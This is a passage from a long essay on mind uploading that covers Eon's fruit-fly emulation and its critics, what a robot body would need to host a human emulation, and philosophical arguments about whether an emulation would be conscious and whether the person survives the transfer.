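Andregg replied that he doesn't regard uploading as "a binary concept" and that it has different levels. Preserving Hope responds that, by that standard, Shiu's 2024 model was already a partial upload before Eon gave it a body, and so is any model that uses real wiring. Andregg also said that the team could not trace the motor neurons because nobody had scanned the fly's body, and that Eon plans to scan brain and body together next time. Shiu conceded more, telling The Transmitter for *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* that the result is "not a full blown copy of a fly" and that he might prefer to call it a digital twin or an embodied model.

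Shiu's description is the accurate one. An upload has to carry over what was particular to one animal, and Eon has not shown that its fly retains anything the original had learned. The visual model doesn't even describe an individual, since its builders made it from a template of many repeated circuits and then trained it on a task. A better test, which Eon's account does not include, would measure activity inside the simulated brain. Flies have a ring of neurons that works as a compass, with a patch of activity that moves around the ring as the fly turns. If the same patch appeared in the model and tracked the virtual fly's turns, that would be evidence of emulation, because a walking controller could not produce it.

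The Transmitter and Eon give different accounts of how Eon connected the brain to the body, but in both, a trained controller produces the walking. The Transmitter reports that the company used deep reinforcement learning, in which a program adjusts a neural network by trial and error to raise a score. Eon says that it chose the mappings between neurons and movements by hand and used controllers trained by imitation. Its co-founder Alex Wissner-Gross denied that the fly was "a reinforcement learning policy mimicking biology". The disagreement may be partly about terminology, since engineers often use reinforcement learning to train a controller to imitate an animal. Outsiders could not check either account, because Eon had released code for the brain model but not for the connection to the body, according to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*.

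### The digital sphinx

About two weeks after Eon's announcement, a team led by Bing Wen Brunton, a biologist at the University of Washington, tested how much a virtual fly's walking proves. In *The digital sphinx* (Brunton et al., 2026), they connected a virtual fly's body to a model of the 302 neurons of the worm *C. elegans*, built from its connectome. The fly's body had 148 sensors for the position and movement of its legs and trunk, which the team connected at random to the worm's 82 sensory neurons. An artificial neural network converted the activity of the worm's motor neurons into commands for 42 actuators in the fly's six legs. The team trained only this network, using deep reinforcement learning, to reproduce the leg movements of real flies.

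The fly walked very realistically. A worm has no legs, and a fly uses more motor neurons for its legs than the worm has neurons in total, so the worm's wiring cannot contain instructions for walking. The trained network had learned to produce those instructions from whatever activity it received.

Claims like Eon's need this kind of control experiment. A virtual fly's walking is evidence for the connectome that drives it only if a wrong connectome does worse. Brunton's worm connectome is an extreme case of a wrong one, and it did well. Benjamin Cowley of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, who was not involved, told The Transmitter that researchers should also ask whether a randomly connected network could produce the same behaviour.

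Brunton and colleagues asserted that a random network would work equally well, but they did not test one. A reviewer for the journal eLife asked them to run the model with a random network, a shuffled connectome or some other simple system in place of the worm. Another reviewer doubted that the sphinx was meaningless. Walking and a worm's wriggling are both rhythmic, so the trained network may have been using a real rhythm from the worm. If so, a worm's brain might do much worse at a task such as steering by sight.

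Brunton's team trained the connection between the sphinx's brain and body, whereas Eon says it set its fly's connection by hand and reused a walking controller. The sphinx experiment shows that realistic walking is weak evidence for a brain model, but because of this difference, it doesn't show how good Eon's model is. Eon could test this by shuffling only the connections within its brain model and checking whether the fly still reaches the banana.

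Newer maps cover the nerve cord that Eon's model lacked. Neuroscience News' *Complete Drosophila Nervous System Mapped* describes a map of around 160,000 neurons, published in Nature in June 2026. Virtual Fly Brain's *The first complete map of a male fly's entire central nervous system* (2026) describes another that runs from the eyes through the brain to the motor circuits in the nerve cord. Modellers could use these maps to replace some of the borrowed controllers with the fly's own wiring.

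The first popular uses of the male map were less ambitious. Gizmodo's *Google Mapped a Fruit Fly's Brain* (2026) describes how developers connected it to the video games Doom and Super Mario 64, where Mario repeatedly bumped into walls. Mineault examined the demonstrations whose code he could find, and most had no complete loop from sensation to movement. One virtual fly appeared to play the rhythm game Beat Saber, but its developer said it could play only the one track it had learned. *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly* (Jin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) used the connectome as the structure of a controller, trained by deep reinforcement learning to move a virtual fly in several ways. The sphinx shows why success at such tasks means little until someone compares it with that of a scrambled network given the same training.

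### What a human brain would expect from its body

Connecting a brain model to a physical machine is easy if the machine only has to do simple things. In 2014 Timothy Busbice, a co-founder of the OpenWorm project, ran a model of the connectome of the worm *C. elegans* on a small Lego robot. A sonar sensor stood in for the worm's nose, and the activity of the model's motor neurons drove two wheels. The robot stopped and backed away from obstacles, though a few lines of ordinary code could have produced the same behavior.

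A human emulation's nervous system would be built around one particular body. Its sense of balance would be fairly easy to supply, because the motion sensors that keep a humanoid robot upright measure rotation and acceleration, as the inner ear does. Limb position would be harder. A robot measures the angle of each joint, but a human brain relies on signals from stretch sensors in hundreds of muscles that the robot doesn't have. Software would have to calculate the length each missing muscle would have at every moment, then produce the nerve spikes its sensors would have sent.

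An emulated person would have a much poorer sense of touch in a robot body than in a human one. A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, and the skin on the rest of the body senses touch too. Humanoid robots mostly rely on cameras, microphones, joint and motion sensors, and force sensors in a few places. The better robot hands also have touch sensors. Figure, an American robot maker, says the fingertips of its Figure 03 can detect a weight of three grams. But in most current humanoids, the emulated person would not feel a tap on the back.

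A robot has no sensor for hunger. In a person, hunger depends on blood sugar, signals from the gut, and hormones from the stomach and body fat. A designer could link it to the battery, simulate a digestive system, or leave it out. Stress, sleep and sexual desire would require similar decisions, because hormones affect all of them. Eon's team faced this kind of difficulty when it chose by hand how strongly a given stimulus should activate a neuron, without measurements that settled the answer. A human emulation would have many thousands of such settings, and a mistake in the pain pathways could hurt the emulation if it can feel anything.

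### Would any body do?

In *The Implausibility of Transmigrating Human Consciousness into a Machine Body*, the historian Michael Bess argues that a generic robot would not preserve the person, because human consciousness depends on a human organism and a human social life. He says the machine would need hormones, pain, disease, hunger and lapses of memory, as well as parents, friends, enemies and work. Without these, he thinks, the transfer might produce some kind of consciousness, but nothing recognisably human. A machine that had them all would be just another humanlike person, and he asks what the point would be. He grants that such a body might last longer than flesh and be easier to duplicate.

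Bess also argues that a person, like a symphony, exists over time, so a snapshot of brain activity captures as little of the person as a millisecond of sound captures of Beethoven's Fifth. This is a good objection to a brief recording from an implant, but a much weaker one to a scan of the brain's structure. A map of the synapses is closer to the symphony's score than to a moment of its sound if long-term memories consist mainly of lasting changes in synapses, as most respondents to McKenzie and colleagues' survey believed.

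His point about the body is stronger, but evidence from people with severe spinal injuries weakens it. Someone paralysed from the neck down loses most movement and feeling below the injury, yet keeps their memories and remains recognisable to family and friends. This is good evidence that staying the same person does not depend on working limbs. We can learn much less from paralysis about the role of body chemistry, because a paralysed person still has glands, a gut and a beating heart, which all affect the brain. Severe thyroid deficiency, for example, can slow thinking and cause depression. A robot without simulated hormones might therefore change someone's character more than a robot without legs would.

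Carboncopies is usually strict about emulation, but it allows that steering a body through pre-programmed controllers may be acceptable for an upload. It insists on preserving thoughts, memory, emotion and conscious experience. So an upload might do well with metal limbs and pre-programmed walking software, provided that a computer also simulated the body's chemistry. Bess asks for a far more complete replica but offers no experiment to show that the extra detail is necessary.

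Even a perfectly transferred mind might change once it was in a robot body. The neuroscientist Karl Friston told Wright that our interactions with the physical environment constantly reshape our synapses. He gave this as a reason why nobody could fully simulate a human connectome, but it also implies that an upload able to learn would gradually adapt to its robot. After ten years without hunger or tiredness, the person might have changed a great deal, as people do after living very differently for that long.

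### What people can already do with robotic arms

Brain implants provide the best evidence that a human brain can operate an unfamiliar machine. In 2012 Leigh Hochberg and colleagues reported that a woman whose limbs were paralysed by a stroke had used an implant to steer a robotic arm, lift a bottle of coffee and drink from it. In 2025 researchers at the University of California, San Francisco reported that a paralysed man had controlled a robotic arm for seven months with only minor adjustments. He used the arm to move blocks, open a cabinet, take out a cup and hold it under a water dispenser.

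Touch feedback can help a person control a robotic hand through brain implants. In a University of Pittsburgh experiment that Sharlene Flesher and colleagues reported in 2021, a paralysed man had two sets of electrodes in his brain. One set read his intended movements, and the other stimulated the area that handles touch whenever sensors in the robotic hand made contact with an object. With this artificial touch, his median time to pick up and move an object fell from about 21 seconds to about 10.

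People with brain implants control robotic arms through a few hundred electrodes at most, so a brain evidently doesn't need its original nerves to use a machine. But their living brains learn to work with the implant, and an upload could do the same only if its synapses could change. If the synapses were fixed, engineers would have to get every connection to the robot right in advance, and the person could never improve on their work.

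### On board or by radio

A human emulation is far too big for the computers that robots now carry. Nvidia's Jetson Thor, a computer launched in 2025 for humanoid robots, has 128 gigabytes of memory. The lower of the earlier estimates for a human brain is 1.3 to 2.6 petabytes, so a robot would need about 10,000 to 20,000 of these computers and a way to power them. With the same amount of memory per neuron, a mouse brain with 70 million neurons would need 8 to 16 of them, and a fly's brain would fit easily on one.

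For the foreseeable future, a human upload would have to run in a data centre and control its robot by radio. A data centre 1,000 kilometres away would add only 10 milliseconds to each round trip, because signals travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond through optical fibre. Wireless links and network equipment often add a few tens of milliseconds more. A touch on the foot takes nearly 40 milliseconds to reach a human brain, but signals inside a robot travel almost instantly, so the network delay would partly replace one the person was already used to. A link through a geostationary satellite would add nearly half a second to each round trip, because the signals would have to travel over 140,000 kilometres. A robot on the Moon controlled from Earth would react more than two and a half seconds late.

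Slow emulation is currently a bigger problem than the speed of light. The Fudan University team's human-scale model took between 1 and 1.8 seconds to compute 15 milliseconds of brain activity. This wouldn't matter in Eon's virtual world, because the physics program can pause while the brain activity is computed. But a real robot that tripped would hit the ground before the emulation had computed the next 15 milliseconds.

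The usual way to deal with delay is to let the robot handle fast reactions itself. Local software would keep it balanced, place its feet and pull its hand away from danger, while the distant mind decided where to go. The human spinal cord similarly handles some reflexes without waiting for the brain. Eon's fly also works this way, so a robot with this sensible design would have the same drawback when used to test the emulation. If the robot walked well, its owner's family would learn almost nothing about whether the mind steering it was a faithful copy.

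Radio control also makes it hard to say where the person is. In "Where Am I?" (1978), the philosopher Daniel Dennett tells a fictional story about himself. The Pentagon asks him to recover a warhead buried a mile under Tulsa. Its radiation harms only brain tissue, so surgeons in Houston remove his brain, keep it alive in a vat, and connect it to his body by radio. Dennett then looks at his own brain. He tries to believe that he is in the vat, being looked at by his own eyes, but he can't.

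He considers three answers. He might be where his body is, but most people think that someone whose brain moved to a new body would go with the brain. He might be where his brain is, but then it is unclear whether he would be tried in California or Texas if he robbed a bank in California while his brain was in Texas. Or he might be wherever he seems to himself to be. This fits his experience at the vat, but people can be wrong about where they are, and workers who operate mechanical hands from a distance can feel as if they were where the hands are.

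Then, deep under Tulsa, the radio links fail. Dennett loses his hearing, voice and sight. A moment earlier he seemed to be in Oklahoma, but now he finds himself without a body in Houston. An upload whose robot was crushed would likewise be blind, deaf and unable to move, but it would still be thinking if the data centre was still running. Dennett's second answer, that he is where his brain is, might not work for the upload, because a program spread over processors in several cities has no single location.

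Later in the story, Dennett receives a new body and learns that the scientists have also built a computer duplicate of his brain. The duplicate gets the same signals as the brain and has been producing the same responses. A switch determines which of the two controls the body, and when he flips it he notices no difference. One day he flips it again, and the other mind speaks through his mouth. Their responses had diverged, and for two weeks the mind that was not in control had felt the body move and heard it talk without being able to stop it.

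## Whether an emulated mind would be conscious

Dennett assumes in his story that the living brain and its computer duplicate both feel things. Many philosophers and neuroscientists would doubt this of the duplicate. In 1974 the philosopher Thomas Nagel suggested that a creature is conscious if there is something it is like to be that creature. There is probably something it is like to be a bat, but not to be a stone. The question is whether there is anything it is like to be an upload that recognises its old friends, laughs at the right jokes and complains that its robot hands are clumsy, exactly as the person would have done. Even a conscious upload might not be the same person as the original, but that is a separate question.

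The main theories of consciousness disagree about which physical systems can be conscious, so whether an emulated mind would be conscious may depend on its hardware. Their predictions differ most clearly in three cases. The first is an emulation on a conventional computer, such as the GPUs in a data centre. The second is the same emulation on neuromorphic chips, whose circuits work more like networks of neurons. The third is a living brain in which surgeons have replaced every neuron, one at a time, with a chip that does the same job in the same place.

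### Fading and dancing qualia

Functionalists hold that mental states depend on how a system is organised and what it does, whatever it is made of. The philosopher David Chalmers gave the best-known argument that this is true of consciousness in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* (1995). Qualia are the felt qualities of experience, such as the redness of red. Chalmers claims that any system with the same fine-grained functional organisation as a conscious being has exactly the same experiences. He defines this organisation as a set of components, the states each can be in, and the rules by which each component's state depends on the others' states and on inputs from outside. The description must be detailed enough to determine the system's behaviour, and he thinks a neuron-level description of a brain is probably enough.

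His argument starts by supposing the opposite:

1. A robot could have silicon chips organised exactly like a person's neurons, behave just as the person does, and feel nothing.
2. A series of intermediate brains would connect the person to the robot. Each has one more neuron replaced by a chip with the same inputs and outputs, so behaviour never changes.
3. Somewhere in the series consciousness disappears, either at a single step or gradually.
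4. A sudden disappearance is very unlikely. One neuron would make the difference between vivid experience and none, and no known fundamental law of nature has such a jump.
5. A gradual disappearance is also very unlikely, because someone in the middle of the series would be fully rational and yet wrong about nearly everything they were feeling.
6. So the robot is probably conscious after all.

Chalmers imagines the person in the middle, Joe, at a basketball game. Joe exclaims at the bright red and yellow uniforms but experiences only a tepid pink and a murky brown. He complains about the noise while hearing only a distant rumble. He sincerely believes that his experiences are vivid, and nothing is wrong with his reasoning.

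The philosopher John Searle imagined a more frightening version, in which you find that you are going blind as the chips go in. You want to cry out, but you hear your own voice say, "I see a red object in front of me." Chalmers replies that nothing in the system could produce your new belief that you are going blind. The remaining neurons are doing just what they did before, and Searle would hardly say that the chips are producing it.

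The fading argument would show only that the robot has some experience. It might still see blue where the person sees red. To rule this out, Chalmers divides the series into ten stages. Red and blue are so different that at least one pair of neighbouring stages must differ noticeably. He imagines surgeons installing the silicon circuit that separates those two stages beside the matching part of a person's brain, with a switch between them. If silicon changed the colours, flipping the switch would make an apple look blue instead of red, and flipping it again would reverse the change. But the person would notice nothing, even while staring at the apple, because the organisation of the brain stays the same. Chalmers finds this even harder to believe than fading.

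This second argument does not show whether an upload's speed would affect its experience, because a circuit that runs much faster or slower than the brain cannot take over part of it. The Fudan University team's model, for example, ran far slower than a real brain. Chalmers thinks it would be arbitrary for speed alone to alter experience.

He is more definite about conventional computers. He extends the fading argument to a single worker who does every neuron's job in turn and keeps a written record of each one's state. He concludes that the whole system is conscious if those records preserve the brain's causal organisation, though the worker doesn't share its experiences. A processor that updates model neurons from memory works in much the same way.

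### Does the argument assume its conclusion?

The philosopher Ned Block objects that if consciousness depends on the brain's material, replacing that material would change Joe's experience. Joe might not notice, because a person's experience can change without the person experiencing the change. Chalmers says that Joe has no "functional pathology". Mogensen (2025), in *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, reports Block's answer that Joe's introspection is failing completely, and that calling it healthy because it functions normally assumes the point in dispute.

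Block is partly right. Chalmers assumes that each chip does its neuron's job, which a critic can accept without granting that silicon can feel. But he also relies on the observation that conscious people who are thinking clearly are generally right about their own experience. All our evidence for this comes from people whose brains consist entirely of living cells. Their brains have both the right organisation and the right material, so we cannot tell which of the two keeps their judgements accurate. If the material matters, we should expect Joe's judgements to go wrong. It is also odd to trust what Joe says about his experience, because his words have the same functional causes as the all-silicon robot's, and anyone who needs the argument has already refused to take the robot's word that it is conscious.

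Chalmers has a further reason for tying experience to the brain's organisation. The molecules in a brain change constantly, and if experience depended on which molecules were there, the colours we see might be switching now without our noticing. This is a good argument against a theory that ties experience to particular molecules, but it is much weaker against one that ties experience to living cells, because a neuron with new molecules is still alive and a chip is not.

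Anyone who denies that silicon can be conscious therefore seems to have to accept that a calm and attentive person could be badly wrong about everything they feel. That is strange, but it does not prove that silicon can be conscious. Mogensen offers a way to deny silicon consciousness without accepting such errors. Suppose an experience is a pattern of activity across a whole living brain. As chips replace neurons, the pattern stays the same, but it becomes less clear whether it still counts as brain activity. He compares this to a bronze statue of Aristotle that admirers gradually replace with gold. It never becomes a bronze of anybody else, but at some point there is no fact about whether a bronze is still there. Similarly, there may be no fact about whether Joe has the original vivid experience, and he definitely has no fainter one. Nobody in the series is then both clearly conscious and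 badly mistaken.

This requires consciousness to have borderline cases, which Chalmers doubts. It also requires each part of an experience to depend on the whole. Otherwise surgeons could replace only the neurons that handle vision, leaving someone who hears normally but sees nothing and doesn't notice. Mogensen considers both assumptions plausible but controversial. They are enough to show that opponents of silicon consciousness have a consistent position.

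A more practical objection is that the replacement could never happen. In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, the neuroscientist Anil Seth gives the example of nitric oxide, a signalling gas that passes through cell membranes. A silicon brain would have to detect it in more places than is feasible. Some spikes also seem to protect neurons from a build-up of harmful oxygen compounds, so a neuron's signals are partly a product of its chemistry. Chalmers can correctly answer that his principle covers only systems that share the brain's organisation. But if an emulation left out chemical signals and the person's behaviour changed as a result, it would fall outside the principle, and his argument would give someone considering an upload no reason to think it conscious.

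### Simulated storms

Searle himself thought that simulating a process does not produce it. A computer model of a storm makes nothing wet, and he thought a computer model of a brain would produce no consciousness. He believed that brains cause consciousness through their biology, as stomachs cause digestion. He said that "a sequence of water-pipes, or a set of wind-machines" could in principle copy the brain's organisation, but he thought they plainly could not feel. Chalmers replies that it is just as surprising that a hundred billion neurons can feel.

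The comparison with storms assumes that consciousness is not a computation, which is the point Searle and the functionalists disagree about. Some simulations do produce the real thing. A computer that simulates a calculator, for example, really does add. Seth, who doubts that computers can be conscious, accepts that simulating a computation is enough to produce it. Rain and digestion are not computations, because they involve particular materials.

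Kanai and Ma (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, argue that a functionalist should require the computer to contain physical states that affect one another as the brain's states do, including when somebody interferes with them. They say it is not enough for the outputs to match or for an observer to be able to interpret the computer's states as those of a brain.

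They illustrate this with a machine that has two bits of memory, x and y. At every step, x takes the old value of y, and y takes the old value of x, flipped if the input is 1. The output is x. If both bits start at 0 and the inputs are 1, 0, 0, 0, the outputs are 0, 0, 1, 0, 1. A lookup table that stores the right output for every possible series of inputs would give the same outputs. But if an experimenter holds y at 0 in the original machine, x becomes 0 at the next step and stays there. The experimenter can't do this to the table, because it has no y. The two machines therefore behave the same but work differently inside, much like an emulation and a mere simulation.

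Kanai and Ma conclude that if consciousness consists in this kind of internal organisation, any machine that physically has that organisation is conscious, even if people call it a simulation. Someone who disagrees must identify what the machine lacks. Searle's storm analogy does not do this, but the two other leading objections do.

### Integrated information theory

The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi developed integrated information theory (IIT), which implies that an ordinary computer lacks the physical structure needed for consciousness. The theory starts from features that every experience is supposed to have, such as being unified, and derives a measure called Φ (phi). Roughly, Φ is high when a system's parts affect one another so strongly that dividing the system would destroy much of its causal structure. In a system whose signals never loop back, Φ is zero. *Consciousness in Artificial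 Intelligence* (2025) points out that such a system can reproduce any pattern of inputs and outputs, so IIT implies that an unconscious machine could reproduce any behaviour.

Under integrated information theory (IIT), a computer's consciousness depends on its physical hardware, not its software. *Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness* (Findlay, Marshall and colleagues, 2024) compares a small network of logical units with a basic computer that simulates it perfectly. Under IIT the two are not equivalent in experience, whatever the simulated network does. The paper concludes that a computer might simulate every neuron in a person's brain without having the person's experience. According to *What we are is more than what we do* (2021), the physical computer would probably break down into many parts with no meaningful causal structure, whatever program it ran. In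 an emulation, billions of model neurons influence one another, but the hardware mostly moves numbers between memory and processors. On this theory, a perfect emulation in a data centre would have almost no consciousness, and none that resembled the original person's.

Neuromorphic chips might do better than conventional chips. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) describes designs that combine memory and processing in the same units and have no central clock, so each artificial neuron runs on its own timeline and affects the others continuously. Their physical connections can loop back as a brain's do. But not all neuromorphic chips work this way, since some use one circuit to simulate many neurons in turn.

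Under IIT, a brain with a silicon chip in place of each neuron could also be conscious, provided that the chips act on each other as the neurons did. Moravec's robot surgeon, however, moves the brain, layer by layer, into a separate computer. If that computer were a conventional one, IIT would imply that the patient gradually lost consciousness while reporting that all was well. This is the same predicament as Joe's. *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence* (2015) uses gradual replacement as an argument against IIT.

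Testing IIT is difficult because two machines can behave identically and still differ in Φ. *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness* (2025) argues that progress in AI will not settle the matter, and that researchers should judge each theory by how well it explains human consciousness. This is sensible, but a theory that succeeds with people could still be wrong about uploads. It could correctly predict which brain activity is conscious but be wrong about why, and we need to know why before we can apply the theory to a computer.

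### Biological naturalism

Seth argues that only living things can be conscious, though perhaps not all of them are. He calls this view biological naturalism, a name Searle also used for his own view.

One objection to mind emulation is that the brain has no clean division between software and hardware. Engineers design computers so that a program gives the same result on any suitable machine. Brains evolved without this separation, and their electrical signals, chemistry, growth and metabolism all affect one another. If a brain's function can't be separated from its physical makeup, nobody can extract the mind and run it elsewhere.

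The other reason concerns what experience is for. Seth holds that the brain constantly predicts its sensory signals and corrects its errors, and that we experience its best guesses. Some of these guesses are about the inside of the body, such as heartbeat and blood chemistry, and help keep the body within the limits it needs to survive. He thinks emotions and the sense of being a self come from this regulation. This regulation extends to individual cells, including neurons, which maintain themselves and rebuild their own parts. A computer doesn't do this. An emulation could include a simulated metabolism, but it wouldn't maintain the processor it runs on.

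The first reason is a strong objection to crude emulations, but if the problem is only that biology affects the signals, a sufficiently detailed emulation could include those effects. Only the second reason would rule out consciousness in a perfect emulation, and it is more speculative. It may well explain why human experience is so concerned with the body, but it does not follow that an existing mind would stop feeling if something else maintained its parts. Every creature we know to be conscious is alive, but each also has a nervous system that processes information in complex ways, so we cannot tell from them which feature is necessary.

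Seth does not claim to have proved his view, and he allows that life does not have to be carbon-based. He thinks artificial consciousness becomes more plausible as machines become more like brains or more like living things. An emulation on neuromorphic hardware would therefore be a better candidate for consciousness than one on GPUs, though still a poor one if it was not alive.

| View | Emulation on a conventional computer | Emulation on neuromorphic chips | Brain replaced neuron by neuron |
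|---|---|---|---|
| Chalmers | Conscious, if it keeps the brain's fine-grained organisation | Conscious, on the same condition | Conscious, on the same condition |
| Searle | Not conscious | Only if the hardware can cause consciousness as a brain does | Uncertain; experience might shrink to nothing while behaviour stays the same |
| IIT | Almost no consciousness | Possibly conscious, depending on the physical circuits | Probably conscious, if the chips affect each other as the neurons did |
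| Seth | Very unlikely to be conscious | Unlikely, but a better candidate | Unlikely, and an exact replacement may be impossible |

An upload's owner could choose its hardware with these disagreements in mind. A conventional computer is not a better choice than neuromorphic chips under any view in the table, and it is clearly worse under two. But most plans for emulation assume a conventional computer.

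### Why asking the emulation would not help

A faithful upload would say that it was conscious, because the person would have said so. Chalmers likewise saw no point in carrying out the switching experiment, because everybody knows in advance that the subject would report that the apple stayed red throughout.

Suppose you think there is a 60% chance that a faithful emulation would be conscious. The emulation will almost certainly say that it can feel whether or not it is conscious, because the same organisation produces the words in both cases. Evidence that is equally likely either way should not change your estimate, so it should still be 60% after even the most moving conversation.

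What the emulation says could help you judge how accurate the copy is. If it said it had gone blind, or failed to recognise its sister, you would have good reason to suspect a fault. Its answers might also show that it had kept the person's memories. But the better the copy, the surer you can be in advance that it will claim to be conscious, and the less you learn when it does.

Having the operation yourself would not show anyone else whether you were still conscious. If the chips preserved your brain's organisation, you would insist that nothing had changed, whichever theory was correct. There is also no instrument that could check. Caitlin Lienkaemper, a theoretical neuroscientist who spoke to the McGovern Institute, says that no theory of consciousness is developed enough for us to have reason to trust a measurement. Even a measurement that worked on people might not work on machines.

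### Expert opinion and the power plug

Without a test for consciousness, some researchers have turned to expert judgement. *Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025) reports a survey of 67 people, conducted in February and March 2025, about digital minds, meaning computer systems capable of subjective experience, including brain simulations. The median estimate was 90% that such systems are possible in principle, and 20% that one would be created by 2030, 50% by 2050 and 65% by 2100. Respondents thought brain simulations were the most likely type to be capable of experience in principle, but expected the first digital minds to be AI systems built with machine learning.

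The 90% figure does not fairly represent the views of scientists or philosophers in general. Caviola and Saad recruited through research groups on digital minds, academic networks, AI research and policy organisations, and their own professional contacts. They also approached people who had published on consciousness and AI welfare. The final group included 18 researchers on digital minds, 18 specialists in AI research and policy, 20 philosophers, cognitive scientists and other academics, 7 professional forecasters, and 4 people who claimed no specific expertise. Caviola and Saad warn that the sample probably has too many people who consider digital minds likely or important. The question was also very broad, so a respondent could answer 90% because some future computer might be conscious and still doubt that an upload on today's GPUs would be.

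Bekkers and Ciaunica (2026), in *Unplugging a Seemingly Sentient Machine Is the Rational Choice*, take the opposite side. They imagine a world with one working plug and two systems that need it. One is an AI that says it is conscious and begs not to die, and the other is an incubator holding a baby born at 36 weeks, who cannot speak. Bekkers and Ciaunica would unplug the AI, and they hold that this harms nobody. They base this on a theory they call Biological Idealism, in which experience is the basic stuff of reality and a living, self-maintaining body is the necessary physical sign of an individual subject. A machine has no such body, so on their theory it can only imitate feeling. The same reasoning would apply to an upload in a data centre.

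Choosing the baby when only one can survive doesn't require that theory, because there is very good reason to think that a newborn can feel, and it is uncertain whether the machine can. The theory makes a difference when there is no baby to save and plenty of electricity. Someone who thought there was even a 10% chance that a pleading upload could suffer would then have a reason to leave it running. Bekkers and Ciaunica can dismiss that reason only if their account of reality is right, and an argument about who should get the last plug is not evidence for that account.

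## Whether the person survives the transfer

Suppose a laboratory destroys Anna's brain while scanning it, then loads the same emulation into two identical robots, A and B. Suppose also that the emulation is accurate and conscious. A wakes in Leeds and B in Lisbon. Each remembers Anna's childhood, intends to finish her half-written novel and asks for her husband. Has Anna survived, and if so, where is she?

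The obvious answer is that she is both robots, but this leads to a contradiction:

1. A is Anna.
2. B is Anna.
3. So A is B, because two things that are each identical to a third are identical to each other.
4. But A is not B. They are in different cities, and someone could destroy A without harming B.

At least one of the first two lines must therefore be false. The "is" in them means numerical identity, or being one and the same thing. A and B are exactly alike when they wake, but they are still two things, just as two new coins are. Every reason for choosing A is an equally good reason for choosing B, so it is hard to see how only one of them could be Anna, and it seems that neither is. Yet if the laboratory had built only A, many people would say that Anna had survived as A, even though A itself would have been no different.

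The case also shows that psychological continuity cannot be the same thing as identity. A person at one time is psychologically continuous with a person at another if an overlapping chain of memories, intentions and traits links them. In an example from the philosopher Thomas Reid, a general remembers his first campaign as a young officer but has forgotten being flogged as a boy, which the officer still remembered. The officer's memories link the general to the boy. Anna's chain leads to both A and B, but she cannot be identical to both, because A and B are not the same person.

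### Who the robots are

Any answer must also cover two simpler cases. In the first, the scan destroys Anna's brain and the laboratory builds one robot. In the second, the scan doesn't harm Anna, so she is still alive when the one robot wakes, as would presumably happen with Musk's snapshot.

The simplest answer comes from the philosopher Eric Olson, who argues in *To be human is to be animal* that we are biological organisms. An organism can't be sent along a cable, and in *The Metaphysics of Transhumanism* (Olson, 2022) he questions whether transferring information could move a human being into a computer. On his view, Anna dies if the scan destroys her, however many robots are made from it. If the scan is harmless, she remains the woman on the table and does not become a robot.

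This never produces a contradiction, but Weber's *Selective Optimism about Mind-Uploading* describes an awkward consequence. Imagine that surgeons destroy all of Anna's body except her brain, which they keep working normally. Her thoughts would continue, so it is hard to deny that she would too. Some biological theorists reply that the organism survives for as long as its brain does. By that reasoning, a person could survive as Bernal's brain in a cylinder, but not as an upload.

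Someone who prefers a psychological theory can avoid the contradiction by adding a no-branching clause, under which Anna is whoever is psychologically continuous with her, provided that there is only one such person. A single robot would then be Anna, but neither A nor B would be if both existed. Now suppose A wakes in Leeds on Monday, and a technician in Lisbon switches on B on Friday. On this theory, A is Anna for four days, and then Anna ceases to exist when B wakes, although nothing has happened to A.

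The harmless scan is a bigger problem for this theory. Both the woman on the table and the robot are continuous with Anna, so the clause implies that neither is her and that a painless scan has ended her existence. Defenders can avoid this result by requiring the continuity to run through the same brain, a position that Weber considers the closest thing to a standard view. The woman on the table is then Anna, but no robot built from a scan is, even when it is the only candidate.

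Robert Nozick's closest-continuer theory, from his *Philosophical Explanations* (1981), ranks the candidates instead. Anna is whichever later being continues her most closely, if it is close enough and has no equal rival. She is therefore the woman on the table rather than the robot if both exist, and the robot if the scan killed the woman and there is only one robot. A and B tie, so neither is Anna. The technician in Lisbon can still end Anna's existence from a distance, and Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, notes that some people will object to making survival depend on outside facts in this way. If the woman on the table dies a week after the scan, Nozick's followers also have to decide whether the robot, having been somebody else all week, then becomes Anna.

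Derek Parfit concluded in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that we worry too much about identity. He imagined surgeons transplanting the two halves of one person's brain into separate bodies, so that two people wake with the same memories and character. If only one transplant had worked, we would say the patient had survived. Parfit thought it absurd to count a second success as the patient's death. He accepted that the patient is not identical to either survivor, but argued that the patient still has what matters, which is the psychological continuity and connectedness he called relation R. Anna has relation R to both A and B, so on his view she should think the two-robot outcome about as good as ordinary survival.

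Parfit's view is harder to accept when the scan leaves the original person unharmed. Suppose the woman on the table is told that her robot is running well and that the laboratory will therefore kill her in an hour. Parfit would say she loses very little, because the robot lacks only her memories since the scan. He compared this to taking a sleeping pill that erases the hour before sleep, which people don't consider fatal. But the woman, unlike someone who takes the pill, does not expect to wake up. Parfit replies that no deep further fact separates the two cases, and that her fear depends on believing there is one.

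*The Personal Identity Dilemma for Transhumanism* describes a related difficulty for people who defend uploading by treating a person as a pattern. They need to explain why we should want to survive in such a different form if their view is right, or how an upload could be one of us if they keep the ordinary idea of a person.

Michael Cerullo, who co-wrote the biostasis survey, thinks identity can branch. On his view, Anna's consciousness continues wherever her psychological structure does, so it continues in both A and B. Wiley and Koene (2015), in *The Fallacy of Favoring Gradual Replacement Mind Uploading Over Scan-and-Copy*, recommend the same approach, with all the descendants having an equal claim to their common ancestor's identity. The relation between Anna and each robot cannot be numerical identity, because A and B would then be the same robot. The view is therefore very close to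 Parfit's, but it adds that consciousness itself continues in every branch. This addition would be hard to test, because each robot would report waking after the scan whether or not the claim was true.

Supporters of branching also disagree about deleting a branch. According to McKenzie and colleagues, some hold that each branch immediately becomes a distinct person, so deleting one is a death. Others think identity consists mainly of memories, so deleting a branch may sometimes be permissible if the memories persist.

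Mark Walker's *Branching Is Not a Bug; It's a Feature* uses the distinction between types and tokens to give an account of personal identity that permits branching. Two copies of *Emma* are two books but one novel. Each book is a token, and the novel is the type. If Anna is a type, the third line of the derivation no longer follows, because A and B can both be Anna without being the same robot, just as two books can both be *Emma*.

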